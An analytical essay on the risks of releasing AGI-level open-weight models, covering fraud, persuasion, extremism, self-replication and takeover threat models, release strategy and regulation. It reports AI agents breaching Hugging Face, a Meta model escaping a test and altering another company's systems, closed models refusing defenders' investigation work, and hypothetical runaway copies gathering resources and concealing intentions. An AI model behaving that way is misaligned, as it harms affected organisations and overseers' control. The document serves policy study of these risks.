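Criminals stole £1.28 billion from British bank customers in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The whole increase came from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Those losses rose 19 per cent to £576 million.

In the United States, the FBI's complaint centre received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26 per cent, according to PPC Land. Americans over 60 lost about $7.7 billion of that, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FTC, the consumer protection agency, counted a record of about $16 billion from its own reports. Many victims never report their losses, and the FTC has estimated that the true cost for 2024 could be as high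 as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

The FBI's 2025 figures are its first to separate out complaints that mention AI. These 22,364 complaints made up 2.2 per cent of the total, and their $893 million in losses made up 4.3 per cent of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams, which tend to take large sums with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a given scam more lucrative.

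British police figures are much smaller but growing fast. According to the City of London Police, victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland named AI in 956 reports in the year to March 2026, up from 193. Their losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Many had seen a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. Some of the increase may come from people becoming quicker to suspect AI.

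All these counts depend on what victims notice. Someone may recognise a clumsy fake video afterwards but never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages, so the counts probably miss many cases. The FBI warns that its figure may be too low. But a fraud that involved AI might have worked just as well without it. To measure AI's effect, investigators would need the success rates of similar scams with and without a model, which no official body publishes.

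Larger claims are often based on the same few numbers. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still about 4 per cent. OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, links over £576 million of British losses to AI. That is UK Finance's total for all authorised fraud, and 60 times the losses that victims told the police involved AI.

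The British totals don't suggest that cloned voices are driving fraud either. If they were, losses to criminals posing as bank staff, police or chief executives should have risen. Losses to fake bank staff and police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to fake chief executives were only £5.6 million. Investment scams reached a record £221.5 million and romance scams a record £39.2 million. Both depend on winning someone's trust, often over a long time, and a chatbot could do this cheaply. But victims can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases recorded in 2025 began with older models or none. UK Finance doubts that this delay explains the whole rise.

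### Persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models could persuade people. In its four experiments, first published in June 2026, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. In most conversations, the partner argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after.

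The models moved people by about 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8 points, and professional fundraisers by 7. The researchers offered cash prizes to the best human persuaders and let the debaters choose the topics. They then gave 43 debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

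In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

The models seem to have won mainly by writing more and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, which would help a fraudster.

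In a romance scam, though, a partner who sends 300 words within a second is obviously not human. A model posing as a person would have to slow down, and would then be about as persuasive as a very good debater. The gang would benefit from the lower cost and from being able to run a thousand such models day and night.

The effects had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September. Among those who replied, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 13 points to 2, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters less for a fraud that ends with a single payment, and in a longer fraud the model can continue the conversation with the victim.

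Persuading paid volunteers to give £1 to a real charity is very different from persuading someone to hand over their savings. The experiments also used only closed models. Today's open models are probably at least as persuasive as one of these, the older ChatGPT-4o, but that is a guess based on their general ability.

### What public weights add, and what banks can stop

A company that hosts a model can close a fraudster's account, and it may find the same script in hundreds of others. Scams are harder to spot than attacks on a computer network, because most of the messages look like ordinary flirting or investment talk. Gangs can also open new accounts.

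With public weights, nobody can cut off a fraud gang's access to the model, and the police have no provider logs to request. The gang could also train the model on its past conversations, marked by whether the victim paid. Hackenburg and colleagues kept most of their transcripts private partly because transcripts marked with results could be used to train models in this way.

The hardware would not be much of an obstacle. A server running 30 copies of Kimi K3 rents for $845 a day and could handle about 3,000 conversations of 14 minutes each in that time. One $1,000 theft a day would cover the rent.

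Existing open models can already write convincing messages, so an AGI-level release would add less risk here than the size of the problem suggests. The main change would be that a model could run the whole operation, maintaining relationships for months and handling problems without a manager.

Criminals still have to move the money, which gives banks a chance to stop them. In 2025 British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's authorisation. To keep losses level, banks would have to stop 85 per cent if criminals tried to take twice as much, and 99.7 per cent if they tried to take a hundred times as much.

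Authorised fraud is harder to stop because the customer insists on paying. Banks can check whether the name on an account matches the payee, which helps when a criminal has redirected a genuine payment but not when the customer means to pay a fake investment firm. Branch staff can sometimes step in, and a scheme that trains them to call the police saved British customers £58.8 million in 2025.

Criminals also need accounts to receive the money. Identity checks make accounts harder to get, but fraud-detection companies report that criminals use fake video to pass these checks, and some victims believe that cloned voices got through telephone banking checks. More than half of the losses Americans reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Banks can do little once a victim has bought cryptocurrency and sent it on.

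Two-thirds of authorised fraud cases in Britain start online, so websites could stop some of them before a bank is involved. In one trial, a large platform caught 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts after UK Finance shared intelligence with it. This kind of defence works the same way whether the criminal uses an open model, a closed model or no AI at all.

### What extremists have done with models

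Extremists want to use models for different purposes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. By July 2026 the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, and it links them to more than 70 deaths. The list shows that attackers use AI, but not how many attacks would have failed without it. It also lags behind events because cases tend to become public only when they reach court.

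Propaganda takes the least ability, and public models already write and translate well, so a stronger one would add little to a leaflet or a post. One-to-one conversation might matter more, particularly for a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night. The persuasion experiments are only loosely relevant, because shifting someone's view on a policy question by a few points is very different from recruiting them to violence.

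Models seem to help with planning fairly readily. In a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, Tech Against Terrorism found that they refused about 80 per cent of requests on explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those on avoiding detection and planning operations. Stating a research purpose raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. Two open models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Among the models with their safeguards in place, open ones were not always less safe than closed ones, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, was among the safest.

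Technical help is the most worrying category and the hardest to judge. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer about weapons that went beyond what a web search would find. But the testers asked each question once and graded only the written answers, and someone with a correct answer is still far from having a working weapon.

Some terrorism researchers, including Andrew Glazzard, expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do. Terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. But a small open model without safeguards has all of these qualities, and nobody monitors its use. This is a good reason to expect more use of small models in simple attacks, but a weaker reason to expect complicated attacks.

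Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: prior knowledge, technical skill, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply much of the prior knowledge and part of the technical skill, but it does less for the other four. A small group still has to buy things without attracting attention, find somewhere to work and keep its members from quarrelling or talking.

Extremist groups are limited by the risk that each extra member might inform on the others. An AGI-level model could weaken this limit by reducing the number of people a plot needs. If each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving the plot away within a year, a group of ten has a 35 per cent chance of staying secret for that year, compared with 90 per cent for one person. Someone who could replace nine advisers with a model would be much harder to find. Police would have to rely more on what that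 person bought or said to friends and family.

### Copies that nobody supervises

In all these cases, a person uses the model for their own purpose. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) considers a model with nobody in charge. It argues that a released AGI could open a cryptocurrency wallet, send payments and rent servers to run copies of itself. It also predicts that someone would soon remove the model's safeguards, and that copies with their own goals would then gather resources, because resources help with almost any goal. The article compares such a model to an invasive species like the cane toad.

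Somebody would certainly try to run an unsupervised agent with a destructive goal. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an early agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but it ran on a very weak model.

UK AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests some of the skills an AI would need to replicate itself: obtaining money and computing power, copying out weights, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on the hardest versions of nine. Models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

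These were laboratory tests of separate skills, with no one trying to shut the model down, so they don't show that a model could carry out the whole sequence in the real world. The models tested were far weaker than those of late 2026, and a public release would remove one of the obstacles, because a model doesn't have to steal weights that anyone can download.

An AI agent without a supervisor has to pay for the chips it runs on. Suppose 30 copies start on one eight-chip server, each costing $1.17 an hour to run, and spend each month's income on running more copies. If each could charge $50 an hour, a human professional's rate, their number could grow more than fortyfold in a month. If enough chips were for rent, they would reach 3.8 million, the number a state with a million chips could run, in a little over three months, but there would not be enough chips for rent.

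But public weights would make that income hard to get, because the agent would have to compete with everyone else's copies. At $1.50 an hour, the number of copies would double about every three months and take nearly four years to reach 3.8 million. An honest agent would operate like a small business with thin margins. The danger is greater in the first weeks after a release, before prices fall, or if the agent steals money or computing power.

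Cloud companies could also switch off the servers they rent out, if they could tell which customers were AI agents. AI Frontiers predicts that people would be unable to turn such agents off. That prediction is more plausible if an AGI-level model eventually fits on a home computer, since there are millions of those and no single company controls them.

### Six months to prepare

Astral Codex Ten considers takeover by open models a limited danger because closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably do what their developers intend, they could warn people about the open ones and help plan a defence. Defenders would still have the advantage after that, because large companies and states would have far more chips than runaway agents are likely to get at first, and could therefore run far more copies of their models.

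The reply depends heavily on that condition. Astral Codex Ten itself says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to a leading closed developer and were supposed to be under its control. If the best closed models had hidden goals too, their advice on dealing with the open ones would be unreliable. Imperfect closed models could still be useful, however, because developers could check their work or use weaker models that they trusted more.

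Six months is within the range of recent estimates of the lag, but not all of that time can be used to prepare. Suppose a developer takes two months to recognise that its new model could survive on its own, and governments take three more to agree on what to do. A six-month lag would then leave one month to act, while a four-month lag would have ended before they agreed. If the weights were stolen, there could be no time left. The developer would also have to tell people what it had found, which could be bad for business, and researchers don't agree on what evidence would count as a serious warning.

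Open models can also become more capable after their release. In early 2025, researchers showed that fine-tuning on about a thousand worked examples could make an existing open model much better at reasoning. An open model might seem harmless when a closed model first raises concern, then reach the same level a month later through a newly published method. Defenders would need to watch existing open models as well as new ones.

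A superintelligent AI might give no warning. Astral Codex Ten expects it to hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so the blog favours preparing for that danger in advance, but waiting for the first serious incident before restricting open models over crime. Concealment would be harder for a public model, because thousands of people would be running it with different instructions, and some would tell it to seize power long before it was able to. The failed attempts would probably be visible, and would give everyone else some idea of what a better model might do.

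## Choosing between release, delay and withholding

A developer that had just trained an AGI-level model could publish the weights, give selected people early access, or withhold the weights. Withholding them delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable model. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights or find a substitute, while a hospital's security team would probably have to wait.

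### Who a delay holds back

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this choice mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute when a developer withholds its model. They can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival's release. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of which lack those options. Opportunistic attackers do little until a capable model is free and easy to get.

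The developer can keep the model under its control, give selected defenders a copy first and publish later, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with hardly any.

If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*).

Publishing the model matters to the group only if the group has no substitute by then, so the same formula gives the share of the model's value that publishing adds for that group. Commey uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table shows the results after one year.

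| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Share of the model's value added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 13 months | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 17 months | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | No substitute | About 0% | Nearly 100% |

At these rates, release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, release adds more for adversaries. With a rate of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release would add 22 per cent for defenders and 82 per cent for adversaries.

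### Putting a value on each gain

Comparing the policies requires estimating what each group would do with the model. Suppose that, with full use of it, defenders would prevent $10 billion of losses a year and sophisticated adversaries would cause $5 billion. At the one-year mark, release would then prevent about $5 billion a year and add about $1.9 billion of harm from sophisticated adversaries. Release would have a net benefit of about $1 billion a year if opportunists caused $2 billion of harm, but a net loss of about $1 billion if they caused $4 billion.

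No one can recall published weights, so Commey adds a one-time cost for harm that persists. In the example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would have an expected cost of $1 billion, enough to cancel a year's gain in the favourable case.

The defenders' $10 billion also depends on how many of them use the model. Extra maintainers can protect programs, languages and countries that one company would not reach by running more copies of the model. But even with wide access to the model, its patches prevent harm only if people install them.

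In this model, safeguards on published weights help because a casual attacker may not bother to remove them, although an expert can. Commey assumes they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 per cent less useful to defenders. The 62 per cent figure looks optimistic, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the result for any amateur to download. Hugging Face already lists thousands of models without refusals.

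Commey finds that, under his starting assumptions, early access for defenders narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. When he tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access in 31 per cent, control in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. When he widened the ranges, control's share rose from 18 to 32 per cent.

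In this model, how often control was best depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse by amateurs than on the adversaries' speed. Control was best in 2.5 per cent of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38 per cent of those with the most. Its share fell only from 25 per cent with the slowest adversaries to 13 per cent with the fastest. Much of the public argument, however, is about whether China would get the capability anyway.

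The rates are illustrative and fit recent measurements poorly. Most estimates put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If another company published an equal model after six months, all three groups could have it by the end of the year, and the first developer's decision would make no difference at that date, even for opportunists. Commey's model treats each group's search as independent, which excludes such shared events. The opportunists' gain of nearly 100 per cent therefore assumes that nobody else publishes an equivalent. That assumption could well hold for the first AGI-level model, particularly if its developer used it to extend its lead.

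### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, technology companies argued for release in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By September more than 230 companies and organisations had signed, according to Lawfare. The later list includes OpenAI, which was not among the first signatories, but not Anthropic.

The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because dependence on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". They would base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid restricting distillation as a technique.

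The breach of Hugging Face supports the claim about defenders, since the company's investigators turned to an open model after closed ones refused to help. It is only one case, and nobody has measured how often closed models block such work. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker, because nobody can yet read a model's weights and correct a mistake in them the way programmers can with source code.

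Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic within days. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for limits on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

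Amodei disputes the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions, but tests can only measure how much a model helps an attacker, not how quickly a country could produce a vaccine.

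Amodei does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails. The obvious answer is that its developer should not publish it, but that amounts to banning that model, and he says he doesn't want to ban open models as a category. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, similarly complains that support for models without dangerous capabilities might soon cover very few of them, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

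Developers that withhold weights and developers that publish them both have money at stake, so neither group's preference is good evidence of what would be best for everyone else. Commey points out that a closed developer keeps its subscription income whether or not withholding improves security. A company that publishes weights can gain users and weaken a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse.

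### Release in stages

A middle course is to widen access only as evidence of safety accumulates. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Less capable models would remain open, while more dangerous ones would stay restricted.

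The main complaint about release decisions is that developers have no common standard. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent with hardly any testing. Licence terms are not an adequate substitute. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

Developers have delayed releasing model weights before, for very different lengths of time. Commey finds that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss came out the day each model was announced.

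A delay helps only if someone uses it to learn something that could change the decision. Testers might discover that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought while the developer can still cancel the release. But cancelling is harder if the developer has already promised the weights by a certain date, as Moonshot did.

A release threshold based only on capability treats two equally capable models alike, even when one has a free equivalent and the other has none. Commey would also consider who has substitutes and how quickly defenders could act. This rule is better for deciding when release is useful, but it is worse at preventing a race because each company could cite the last company's release to justify its own. If the standard binds only some developers, the least cautious developer decides when everyone gets the capability.

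### Waiting for a first incident

Alexander expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually but would not fight them now. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public resents paying to prevent a disaster, then demands drastic action after the first serious one. He thinks campaigning early would use up goodwill and probably fail against a large coalition of companies. He would publish an honest prediction, wait for an incident and let governments react to it, saving his effort for dangers that would give no warning, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI.

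He also thinks the supporters of open weights have a point. Users can truly own only the models they can download, and if AI becomes essential to ordinary life, he would like people to have an alternative to renting it from a few companies. He thinks openness is unlikely to turn out to be safe, but that its possible benefits justify letting its defenders try.

The argument that early harms will give governments time to restrict later models is most convincing for crime that grows gradually. If fraud or hacking doubled after a release, a government could restrict the next model before losses doubled again. The argument is much less convincing for a single jump in ability, or for biological attacks, which may be too rare to give such warning.

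He also assumes the government could do something useful once it panicked. A ban would stop new releases and make old models harder to find, but it would not remove the copies people already had. If the model involved in the first incident were already AGI-level, attackers could keep using it while Congress debated what to do next.

Early evidence on the political prediction is mixed. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A month later, the United States still had not restricted Chinese models. Perhaps the attacks did too little damage to cause a panic, but it is unclear how much damage would be enough.

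### A head start for defenders

Early access for defenders tries to secure some of the benefits of release before attackers get the model. To succeed, defenders have to install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as

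(μ / (μ + λ)) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

He starts by assuming that μ is 2.5, which means selected defenders take about five months on average. The table applies the formula to that case and two harder ones.

| Head start | Defenders take 5 months, adversaries 13 | Defenders take 5 months, adversaries 4 | Defenders take 24 months, adversaries 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 9% | 2% |
| 3 months | 42% | 34% | 10% |
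| 1 year | 70% | 45% | 26% |
| 2 years | 72% | 45% | 33% |

A longer head start soon stops helping much. In the middle column, a second year adds almost nothing, because by then the defenders have either finished or lost the race. Faster installation helps much more than a longer head start. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. By this formula, a delay that short would rarely be enough unless the defenders had already done most of the work.

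The formula describes one typical defender, so it doesn't account for which defenders get early access. Hugging Face, for example, was not one of the roughly 150 organisations with access to Mythos 5. A head start is most useful if these organisations make software that millions of others use, because one fix then protects everyone who installs it. It helps a hospital much less if no participating company maintains the hospital's old equipment.

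Each additional recipient also increases the chance of a leak. If each one independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights during the head start, 150 recipients would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one leak, and 1,000 recipients a 63 per cent chance. The developer can largely avoid this risk by hosting the model itself, as Anthropic does, but defenders then have to send their confidential code and logs to the developer's servers.

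The White House announced a related scheme, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. This clearing house checks reports of software flaws found with AI and passes the most important to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement describes work on incoming findings but includes no figures for how quickly anyone has repaired the flaws, and without such figures no one can tell whether early access has protected anything.

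He would tie publication to progress on repairs, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not install them alone. That is more sensible than a fixed date, but it needs a limit, because some owners will never finish their repairs and a developer that didn't want to publish could cite them indefinitely as a reason to wait.

Commey also suggests two ways to help organisations that are attacked before a public release. They could keep a tested model on their own machines, or a provider could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity it had checked. Either would have helped Hugging Face without releasing the same model publicly.

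### What governments can still control after release

Once weights are public, governments can still influence who gets the hardware, who hosts the model and who buys services based on it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that most users must pass through and where a government can intervene, so the weights file is no longer one once thousands of people have it.

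Chips are the most obvious thing to control. Controls on them limit how many copies of the model a hostile state can run and slow its training of a successor, but they do little against a group that needs only eight chips for a weekend.

Amodei claims that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. That may be true, but China depends less on those chips to stay close behind. Moonshot matched Grok 4 with a small fraction of the computing power used for Grok 4, and Amodei himself says that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

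A second possibility is to restrict hosting. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He accepts that some people would still get the weights, but he argues that laws against guns and child sexual abuse material make both harder to obtain even though they don't stop everyone either.

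This argument is reasonable for very large models, because an amateur who found Kimi K3 on a file-sharing network would still need a cloud company willing to rent out the hardware. It fails for a small model that can run on a gaming graphics card. The ban would therefore weaken as developers distilled the dangerous ability into smaller models, so regulators would have to test those as well.

Offshore servers are the other gap. MacCarthy concludes that the United States needs China's cooperation, and Amodei thinks cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since China has as much to lose. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise prefers action through the companies that provide access to models. It would drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims and have serious side effects.

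Governments can influence suppliers through procurement by refusing to buy services built on untested models. MacCarthy would go further and make safety compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States. Honest suppliers would have a strong reason to comply, but procurement rules have little effect on criminals, who don't seek government contracts. Procurement is therefore better at reducing dependence and hidden defects than at preventing attacks. Agencies still have to keep track of which models they use. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, Hindustan Times reports.

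Restrictions on American developers could also backfire abroad. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, so they would build on Chinese models if the United States stopped publishing open ones. This is a good reason not to ban ordinary open models, but a much weaker reason to publish a dangerous one, because foreign users' need for a model does not make it safer.

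Resilience is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on controlling the model's users. Faster patching, screening of DNA orders and checks on bank payments work against attackers whichever model they use. They take years to build, so governments would need to start before an AGI-level release.

### American and European rules in December 2026

The United States has no general restriction on publishing or using open weights. In August, MacCarthy described a new federal safety review of the most capable models as secretive and voluntary in name only, since a company that refused might face export controls. The review apparently leaves out open models, and he thinks Meta's plans show why this is a problem. Meta's closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke out of a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta intends to publish the weights of version 1.2, which the review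 would not cover.

Testing an open model would show what attackers could get from it if the tester first removed the safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The usual objection to testing open models, that users can remove the safeguards afterwards, is a good reason not to test only the version with refusals.

Officials have so far preferred pressure to bans. In November, Reuters reported in a story carried by Hindustan Times that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was not clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation could face sanctions, but none had followed.

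Disclosing where a model comes from would help customers who want to know, but it would do nothing to stop misuse. It might also mislead people about risk, because a Chinese model running on an American server raises different concerns from one that sends data to China. Companies already have legal reasons to be careful. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that an American company subject to export controls could violate them through the way it works with a Chinese model.

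The government has drawn a lesson for its own systems similar to the one other countries drew from the Fable 5 order. According to Commey, a national security memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no supplier or adversary can switch off or substantially change a system they depend on. It allows them to adapt open models where ordinary commercial access would be unsuitable.

A law that required a licence to publish weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but proposes speech protections for any licensing system either way.

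The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, exempts freely licensed open models from some documentation requirements. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights.

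A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on the model, because a developer cannot watch how people use downloaded weights. Mistral reportedly committed to the code in 2025. Europe can penalise a company that does business there, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

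### China's draft export rules

China's proposed export controls could affect the supply of open models more than any US or EU measure, because Chinese companies publish most of the best ones. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The consultation ended on 15 November, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

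Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that met at least one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists these as using at least 10²⁶ operations in training, having at least 2 trillion weights, or ranking in the world's top ten on some public measure. No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to meet the first test, but four met the second, including Kimi K3. The third is vague because the draft names no ranking and includes measures as different as performance, safety and usage.

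The treatment of a model above these thresholds would depend on how it reached foreign users.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or API | No export licence |
| Chinese company's own servers abroad | Could qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other overseas deployment, or weights licensed to a foreign company | Licence |
| New open release | Automatic licence after registration |
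| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse while encouraging open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft supports both aims, since it would ban exports of some AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, defence or government systems but let most open releases go ahead once the developer had registered. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the rules could still hamper laboratories as models grow, and that Alibaba plans some with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

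One part is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, including by licensing model weights, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The firm stresses that registration is not a licence. The law firm Akin adds, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), that exactly which activities companies must register remains unsettled.

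Chinese developers responded in different ways. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account linked to state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release by 22 October. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although its 2.8 trillion weights put it well above the size threshold. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. The timing suggests that the draft influenced some of these decisions, but Alibaba may also have wanted to sell access.

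The exemption for technology already public gives developers a reason to hurry. As ChinaTalk points out, a company with a large model almost ready could publish it before the rules are final. Safety testing would be the easiest step to shorten.

An AGI-level Chinese model would almost certainly rank in the world's top ten. Under the draft, the government would know about its release in advance, and officials who saw the model as a military asset could decline to grant the licence automatically.
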